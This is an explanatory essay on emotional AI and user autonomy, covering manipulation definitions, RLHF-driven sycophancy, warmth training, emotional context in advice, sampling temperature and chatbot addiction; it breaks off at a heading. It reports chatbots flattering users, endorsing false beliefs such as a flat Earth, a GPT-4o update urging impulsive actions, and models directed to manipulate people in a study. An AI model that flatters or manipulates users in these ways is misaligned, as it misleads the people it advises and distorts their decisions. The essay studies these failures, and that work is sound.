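# Emotional AI and User Autonomy in Conversation, Recommendations and Decisions

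## Emotional influence, autonomy and how a chatbot produces its replies

Emotional AI is artificial intelligence that detects, expresses or responds to human emotion. Some of it is specialised, such as software that detects anger in a caller's voice. Much of it is now general chatbots, which people use for comfort and encouragement although nobody built them mainly for that. Such systems can influence people through their feelings as well as through reasons, and people may find it hard to tell afterwards which influenced them.

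In an invented example, someone comes home upset after a bad day and asks a chatbot whether to quit their job. The first replies are sympathetic, and a few messages later the chatbot produces an argument for leaving. Over the following week, the person's social media feed and shopping apps show retraining courses, then loans for people between jobs. The example involves three kinds of use, or settings: emotional support (the sympathy), a decision task (whether to quit) and recommendation (the courses and loans).

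Most of this is realistic. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) report in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that more than 200 million people a month ask generative AI for financial advice. They also describe a feature OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for ChatGPT to use in later answers.

Emotional influence is a change in what a person feels, believes or does, brought about through feeling, attachment or tone. If a chatbot mentions a three-month notice period to someone considering resigning, and they decide to wait, the influence is hardly emotional. If they resign because the chatbot seemed to be the only one on their side, the influence is emotional. Most real conversations will mix both kinds of influence.

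Reading emotion and expressing it are separate abilities. A system reads emotion when it infers a person's state from their words, voice, face or behaviour, and expresses emotion when it produces the outward signs of a feeling. A feed can respond when someone lingers on posts about burnout without expressing any sympathy, while a scripted birthday greeting expresses warmth without detecting anything. Chatbots do both, and neither requires the machine to feel anything.

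*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI companions as chatbots designed for emotional engagement, often through an intimate social role, and notes that some have tens of millions of active users. People also become attached to ordinary assistants they started using for work. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement". This leaves open which entanglements are warranted and what exactly autonomy is.

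### What autonomy can mean

User autonomy can be defined as a person's capacity to form preferences they endorse on reflection and to make decisions based on them, but researchers have not agreed on a definition. Shin (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users’ Digital Well-Being*, reviewed 240 papers and found 46 in which autonomy meant the machine's independence from its user, nearly the opposite of what researchers sought to protect in the other papers.

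Psychologists usually start from self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's account of motivation, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection to others) to stay motivated and thrive. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students who rely on AI, describes autonomy as the need to experience one's actions as volitional and as one's own. Shin describes the same need as freedom from external control, which is not equivalent. Someone who asks a trusted friend what to do, and gladly does it, acts volitionally even though the advice came from outside.

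The volitional reading seems better. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for extended reality, also adopts it. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on assistive technology, objects to designers who equate autonomy with doing things alone. In the cases it covers, technology that pushed people towards self-reliance regardless of their wishes often left them isolated. So the person in the example does not lose autonomy merely by asking a chatbot for help.

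Philosophers tend to care more about where a preference came from than about how acting on it feels. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

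A narrower version concerns skilled judgment within one domain. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI support can weaken someone's judgment in one field and leave it intact elsewhere, and that some of these losses are acceptable. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may still be better off if they produce better code with an assistant than they did before. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez worry much more about people losing control over decisions and values. For the person thinking of quitting, the skill at stake is something like the ability to judge whether the job is wrong for them or they have just had a bad week.

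*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority to decide and the practical means to use it, from perceived autonomy, which is the experience of freedom. A recurring worry in those papers is that a system can preserve the experience of freedom while narrowing a person's choices. The review's example doesn't quite fit, because it concerns users of recommender systems who had noticed the control and told the researchers Sankaran and Markopoulos that they felt in the grip of a "puppet master". A clearer example would be someone who feels free to choose among five paid courses and never learns that the feed left out the ones that cost nothing. People are open to this partly because, as *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* argues, they often see algorithms as impartial extensions of themselves, when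 the algorithms represent the interests of third parties.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users felt self-directed when they talked through their lives with a chatbot, although the chatbot constrained how they did so. They also felt more capable, but the paper warns that this feeling may mislead them.

A person can evidently produce a piece of work and still feel little ownership of it. The students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* described their work as empty and hollow, and one reported that "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". They were also under deadline pressure, so the AI was not the only cause. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not give a person control over what that output does.

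### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives the most usable definitions for AI. It defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

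Nudging and coercion act on the choice itself, nudging by changing how the options are laid out and coercion by forcibly restricting them. If someone is considering quitting their job, a chatbot that compares their savings with the likely months without pay is using rational persuasion. An app that lists "stay until you have an offer" first is nudging them. A message claiming, without evidence, that all their colleagues secretly despise them is manipulation.

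The definition of manipulation is less settled than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts into three types, each with well-known counterexamples. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason or stays hidden, it excludes guilt trips and nagging, because their targets know what is happening. If it is any non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview. Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery (leading someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a skewed focus of attention) explain gaslighting well but nagging badly. Accounts that treat it as pressure have the opposite problem. Some philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

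Nudges are the most disputed case. More patients may choose an operation if the surgeon tells them it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudges say that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The reply in the encyclopedia is that passengers in a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other either, but this does not entitle anyone to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The same argument applies to chatbots. A developer can fairly say that every reply has some tone and no neutral one exists, but that does not make every tone acceptable, least of all one the developer chose because it keeps people talking.

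Many of these definitions are also hard to apply to AI, because they require the manipulator to intend to manipulate. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed, and its developers may have wanted only satisfied customers. It is therefore more practical to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Appealing to emotion does not necessarily undermine judgment. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs appeal to emotion, and so does the Golden Rule when people imagine themselves on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these do not seem manipulative just because they appeal to emotion. It also reports the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation, much as a belief is faulty when it is false, so fear of a real danger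 is appropriate.

Feelings also carry information about one's own thinking. Buijsman and colleagues stress the sense of doubt or certainty that accompanies a judgment and helps people recognize when to slow down. Most tools support this sense. A damaged shovel looks damaged, and a radiologist can see when a patient has stopped holding their breath and the scan will be useless. AI systems mostly give no such sign when they fail, so users can make mistakes without feeling any doubt. In the example, dread on a Sunday evening may be among the best evidence the person has about the job, so a chatbot that soothes the dread could mislead them as badly as one that intensifies it.

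Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's deliberation even if it doesn't change what they believe or do. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

They tested both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards instead. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second.

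Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more, though these correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, the number of manipulative phrases appears to be a poor predictor of their effect. Manipulation by a model is also a process harm even when it fails to change beliefs or actions.

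### Why ratings and behaviour need separate measurements

Asking people how far an AI has influenced them is reliable only if they can tell. Many researchers do ask. Shin found that most of the 114 papers that treated well-being as a design goal relied on users' self-reports.

Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three comparable stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and rankings moved towards the AI's. Participants said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability and answer quality, showed no detectable change. The sample may have been too small to detect small shifts in opinion. Even so, a company that tracked only satisfaction scores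 would have missed a substantial change in behaviour.

People's opinions of an AI can also change without their behaviour changing. In a charitable-giving study that Rahman and colleagues cite, an AI's personality affected how trustworthy people found it but not their donations. In another, radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. Satisfaction may not track the amount of help people get, either. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), the way the AI delivered its assistance affected how satisfied people were, regardless of how much they received. It therefore makes sense to define reliance as acting on an AI's output, or returning to it, whether or not the person says they trust it.

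Self-reports are still somewhat informative, though. In the persuasion scenarios of *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who rated their own autonomy higher were persuaded less often. Feeling free may protect people against persuasion. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so saying no may have made them feel freer.

### How a language model writes a reply

A chatbot is a product with a language model inside it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The model writes new text one small piece at a time, whereas a recommendation feed typically ranks items that already exist.

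The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a reply begins "I'm so sorry you're", the model might give "going" a probability of 60%, "feeling" 25% and "dealing" 10%, with the remaining 5% spread over thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). The software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature makes the picks more or less varied. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Many recent models first write out intermediate reasoning, which they produce in the same way.

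The "text so far" has a maximum length, called the context window. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation up to that point and, if the product has a memory feature, stored notes about the user that the system adds. Anything outside the window can affect the reply only through what the model learned in training. A chatbot can respond to emotion without a separate emotion detector because the user's words are part of this text. For example, the words "I can't face going in tomorrow" raise the probability of consoling words in the reply.

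The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and so learns how people console, argue and sell, among other things. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They can show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

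A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right, but no such check exists for a question such as whether to quit a job. For questions like that, developers rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The raters see the reply but usually not what happened to someone who followed it.

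## How training makes models warm and agreeable

### From ratings to rewards

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the person who wants to quit their job. One calls the plan brave, and the other points out that the person's savings will last two months. The rater picks a favourite within a minute or so. Preference training uses huge numbers of these choices, and a slight bias in them can become a strong tendency in the model.

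People cannot rate every reply a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one reply to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring reply. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

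*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. β represents how hard the developer optimises.

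In a hypothetical example, raters prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.2, and the original model agrees in 30% of its replies. Training raises that share to 54% with β at 5 and to 76% with β at 10, even though raters only slightly preferred agreement.

The effect also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 1% of the time, β at 5 would bring this to just under 3%, so sycophancy should stay fairly rare on questions the model already answers reliably. However, Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few sycophantic replies with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, score gaps often favoured agreement, and the direction of the gap predicted whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

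### Why nobody has to intend it

A rating given right after a short exchange reflects how the reply felt. This favors agreement, which is pleasant right away, over correction, which is unpleasant at first and helps only later, if at all. Raters also can't check everything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

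The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

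OpenAI's published behaviour rules already discouraged sycophancy, so the model's flattery was hardly deliberate. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company launched it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

A liking for flattery is at most part of the reason human raters prefer agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for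 agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

The exceptions are worrying, though. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose creators recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So the gap seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a model can learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even from examples in which agreement was deserved. They did not train models on these datasets, so they could not measure how much this happens. Given Shapira and colleagues' result, a small gap is not very reassuring by itself.

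The problem comes from the language models that developers use as judges as well as from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

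They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on these criteria. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value and 37.9% under a neutral judge. For supportiveness, the gap between the two opposed versions was 6 points. The effects were modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values expecting them to cause trouble. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

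### Training for warmth

Sycophancy can also increase when training contains no ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. They then trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

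An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. They required GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail while validating the user's feelings and using caring language, an inclusive "we" and the tone of someone talking to a trusted friend. The models trained on these rewrites may have learned to validate users' beliefs as well as their feelings.

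Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions, all with checkable answers. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

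Any retraining can damage a model, so the comparison needed controls. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. The most informative control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on these conversations made about as many errors as before, or fewer. Retraining itself is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in more than warmth.

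Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect, though one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

It is still unclear why warmth reduces accuracy. One possibility is that people who write warmly also tend to soften bad news and tell white lies, so a model that learns the style from human text learns those habits too. Another is that earlier preference training had already linked warmth to agreement. The results may not fully apply to current products, because the models tested are now fairly old and companies can use more elaborate training that rewards warmth and accuracy together. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple methods like theirs.

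### When the user is upset

A user's emotion can also change the advice they get. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, using decisions much like the one in the quitting example. In one scenario, a 29-year-old office worker wants to become a full-time writer. They have about 500 followers, earn about US$75 a month from writing and have savings for six months. The other scenarios involved borrowing to expand an online shop and emigrating without a concrete plan.

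Each scenario had three versions. In the cold version, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the neutral version, they gave the same facts over several messages. The distressed version matched the neutral one but added burnout, loneliness or desperation. In every version, the user then announced the decision, asked "Good choice, right?" and, after the model's answer, demanded reassurance. Comparing the neutral and distressed versions separates the effect of emotion from that of conversation length.

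The researchers ran each version six times on six commercial models, for a total of 324 conversations. Another AI scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged the plan. The average score was 12.2 for the cold version, 18.6 for the neutral one and 31.5 for the distressed one. The 12.9-point difference between the neutral and distressed versions is a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.51), with a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 to 19.7. The difference between the cold and neutral versions was not statistically significant.

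| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The change was significant in every model except Claude Opus 4.8. Google's more expensive model had the largest increase of all, so paying for a company's top model did not reliably help. Each figure in the table is based on only 18 conversations, so the exact ranking is uncertain, especially for the two Gemini models. Scores from a second AI judge, made by a different company, showed the same overall pattern.

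Most of these scores are still low. Even with a distressed user, only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above the midpoint, so the typical reply still warned the user, but less strongly. The absolute levels are uncertain, because two human coders gave scores about 24 points higher than the AI judge did. The scale also mixes kindness with endorsement. One of its eight items is a supportive tone, and moving from the bottom to the top of that item alone would add 12.5 points. Tone could therefore explain part of the change in the four models with the largest increases, but not all of it.

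A further difficulty is that the distressed version adds evidence about the job as well as emotion. The would-be writer says that they can only breathe when they write and doubts they can hold on otherwise, which, like the Sunday-evening dread in the quitting example, is relevant to whether they should stay. A good adviser might reasonably become somewhat more open to their leaving, though not more optimistic about living on US$75 a month.

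Emotion has much less effect on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short emotional sentences in front of test questions in mathematics, medicine, reading and other subjects. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. Using stronger wording, or sentences written by people rather than an AI, made little difference. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

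In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychology experiment in which players learn over 100 rounds which decks of cards lose money in the long run. On average, emotion had no significant effect. In one set-up, anger made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it made GPT-oss-20b settle later.

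These weak results don't contradict Shin and colleagues. Someone who says they are furious and then asks an arithmetic question has not given the model an opinion to agree with, and in a card game there is nobody to please. The would-be writer, by contrast, has a plan, wants approval and has made it clear that they don't want disagreement. Being closed to disagreement seems to matter even without distress, so the people who most need an objection may be the least likely to get one. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2% of replies to users who signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users.

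### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had ruled against someone, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

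Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either took their side or didn't, and the agreeable version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

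In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others, a difference of roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. One reason may be that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

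Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI more. In the live conversations and one of the imagined-conflict experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. A company that trains on ratings and tracks return visits would therefore see the more sycophantic model as an improvement.

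One of the experiments also varied the tone, giving some people a friendly, humanlike reply and others a neutral, machinelike one with the same verdict. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but knowing this didn't protect them from its influence. The change in their judgments therefore came from the verdict. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this suggests that warmth causes much of its harm indirectly, by making a model more likely to give the wrong verdict.

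The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. They compared endorsement with criticism, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than agreement making them surer. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took attempts at a neutral reply as mild approval. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after a single exchange. A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, discussed under emotional support, covers longer use.

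### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a plan

None of this means that a chatbot should be cold to someone in distress. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people in the US who already used general chatbots for emotional support, some of them through a four-week diary. Many had turned to a chatbot because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. They valued immediate responses, a lack of judgment and help putting their feelings into words. "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot", one said.

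These benefits are real, and they may help people think. People can better decide what to do about a problem once they can say what it is, and shame can keep them from saying it. The experiences of eighteen volunteers who were already regular users don't establish how common such benefits are, and participants also described how one-sided validation had distorted their views. But an AI that corrected people every time they confessed something would probably drive away those it could have helped.

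Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider it appropriate for a reply to acknowledge an experience or respect a genuine preference, but sycophantic for it to endorse a claim or self-assessment that needs correcting. The would-be writer knows best whether they are exhausted, but their exhaustion does not affect whether US$75 a month will cover the rent. A model can take the exhaustion seriously, and even treat it as a reason to change jobs, while giving the same estimate of their finances that it would give a cheerful person.

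If someone says they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" sounds gentle, but Cheng and colleagues class it as sycophantic because it approves of the action. People also tend to hear approval in neutral replies, so a chatbot that consoles someone may leave them thinking it agrees with their plan unless it explicitly says otherwise.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. At least one commercial model can already disagree this way some of the time. In a conversation that Shin and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.8 told a distressed user that it valued their conviction, but that simply answering "Yes, good choice" would not be respecting them. It then asked whether they wanted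 to go to a new country or to escape from where they were.

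## Random variation and confident wording in a model's answers

Training sets how likely a model is to console, warn or encourage someone, but chance decides which of these a particular person gets on a particular evening. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and pᵢ is the probability of picking that token. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small T stretches the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token comes up more often. A large T shrinks them until all the tokens are almost equally likely. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software picks the highest-scoring token every time at that setting.

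A real reply results from many such picks, often hundreds, but this example treats a whole reply as one pick to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose the person who came home upset asks "Should I quit?" and only three replies are possible. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which sum to 13.52, so the third reply has a probability of 1.65/13.52, or about 0.12.

| Reply | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
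|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until you have another offer | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| It depends on your savings | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Yes, quit | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose the person wants to hear "Yes, quit" and asks up to five times, each time in a new chat. At T = 1, the chance of missing that reply all five times is 0.88 to the fifth power, about 0.52, so the chance of getting it at least once is about 0.48. At T = 0.5, the chance of getting it at least once is about 0.16. With up to ten attempts, these chances rise to 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.30 at T = 0.5.

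So a reply that the model gives about one time in eight turns up in nearly half of these searches. The person stops when it appears, perhaps after four replies that didn't recommend quitting. Together, the five replies suggest that the model usually doesn't recommend quitting, but the person may well remember only the last one and tell a friend that the AI said to quit.

They can end up there without being dishonest. People naturally reword a question after a disappointing answer, and wording does affect answers, so the search can feel like learning to ask properly. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), researchers interviewed 20 people about Microsoft's Copilot. Participants often blamed themselves when it didn't return what they wanted, and thought a more specific prompt would have worked. A few saw the varying quality as "something of a lottery", which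 is closer to the truth when the prompt hasn't changed.

The figure of 0.48 applies when each attempt starts in a new chat. In a single long chat, the model's input includes its earlier answers and the person's disappointment, and sycophancy would probably raise the chance of a "yes" above 0.48.

Lowering the temperature makes this kind of search harder, but it doesn't make the advice better. If the highest-scoring reply is bad, a model at T = 0 will give it every time.

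### Do varying replies work like a slot machine?

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon examined eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, for *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025). They proposed that variation in a chatbot's replies may itself keep people coming back. According to Iyer's summary of their reasoning in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), users can't predict whether the next reply will please them, so each message carries an uncertain reward. Such rewards tend to increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, as happens when someone plays a slot machine.

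Shen and Yoon listed three other "dark addiction patterns". One is the way replies appear word by word or fade in, which may act as a cue that a reward is coming. The others are notifications and empathetic, agreeable replies.

In the quitting example, the reward comes about once in 8 attempts at T = 1 and once in 28 at T = 0.5. The comparison with gambling is loose, because a chatbot user, unlike a slot-machine player, can often improve the odds by asking a better question, and most replies are at least somewhat useful. The comparison fits best when someone keeps regenerating a reply in the hope of a nicer one. Shen and Yoon also built their case from chatbot interfaces and earlier research on addiction, so their claim is a hypothesis about users rather than a finding.

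They and three colleagues later analysed 334 Reddit entries, written up to April 2025, in which people described their chatbot use as addictive (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*). Researchers still dispute whether such use amounts to addiction. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described a chatbot dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with other parts of life and 23% described failed attempts to cut down.

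The researchers identified three patterns of use. The most common was immersion in fictional worlds and characters, with 125 entries. Another 86 entries described attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 described compulsive searching for information. The remaining entries didn't clearly fit any of these patterns.

People also named product features that they thought had drawn them in, which the researchers sorted into nine kinds. Of the 48 roleplayers who named any feature, 22 named customisation and 17 named the limitless range of what a chatbot can produce. Among those attached to a companion, 13 of 37 named its agreeableness and 11 named emotional manipulation through humanlike design. Character.AI, for example, warned users on its account-deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared".

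Random variation was not among the nine. Agreeable replies and instant feedback, two of the four patterns from 2025, reappeared. One user blamed the variety of new responses for ruining their attention span, but they were comparing AI search with ordinary browsing and social media, so they may have meant the range of available answers rather than random differences between them.

Users mostly described something like the opposite of an uncertain reward. Shen and colleagues call it the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people can get exactly what they want with very little effort. Accounts of recovery weakly support this. In 18 of 19 entries about roleplay, people said that hobbies or substitutes such as writing their own stories, drawing or gaming had helped, which suggests that the stories mattered more to them than the element of chance. People found simply trying to break the habit helpful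 in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15.

These accounts can't rule out the slot-machine idea, because users don't see the temperature setting and a gambler can be hooked by unpredictable payouts without naming them as the cause. But the researchers drew on the 2025 list when they developed their categories, so they are unlikely to have missed complaints about unpredictable replies.

An experiment could settle the matter by giving people the same model at different temperatures for several weeks and measuring their attachment or use. Nobody appears to have published one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured attachment, but the researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship, not how random its answers were.

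The closest test with language models comes from Chai, a platform where people talk to chatbots for entertainment. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the software choose one of three small models at random for each reply. During a 30-day trial, new users given this blend spent more time chatting and were more likely to come back than other users given any of the three models alone or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5.

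The blend was both more varied and more unpredictable, so either could explain the result. Lu and colleagues could have separated the two by also testing a version that rotated the models in a fixed order. Some of the researchers worked for Chai. The paper also gives each group's size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

An experiment from years before chatbots ran on language models tested an animated exercise coach that spoke from a script. The coach either used the same phrases every day or picked its phrases, topic order and background at random. When it varied, the 24 older adults who took part talked to it on more days but walked less. The study was small and the system was very different from today's chatbots, but the result suggests that variety can increase use without increasing the benefit.

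### When one answer hides the others

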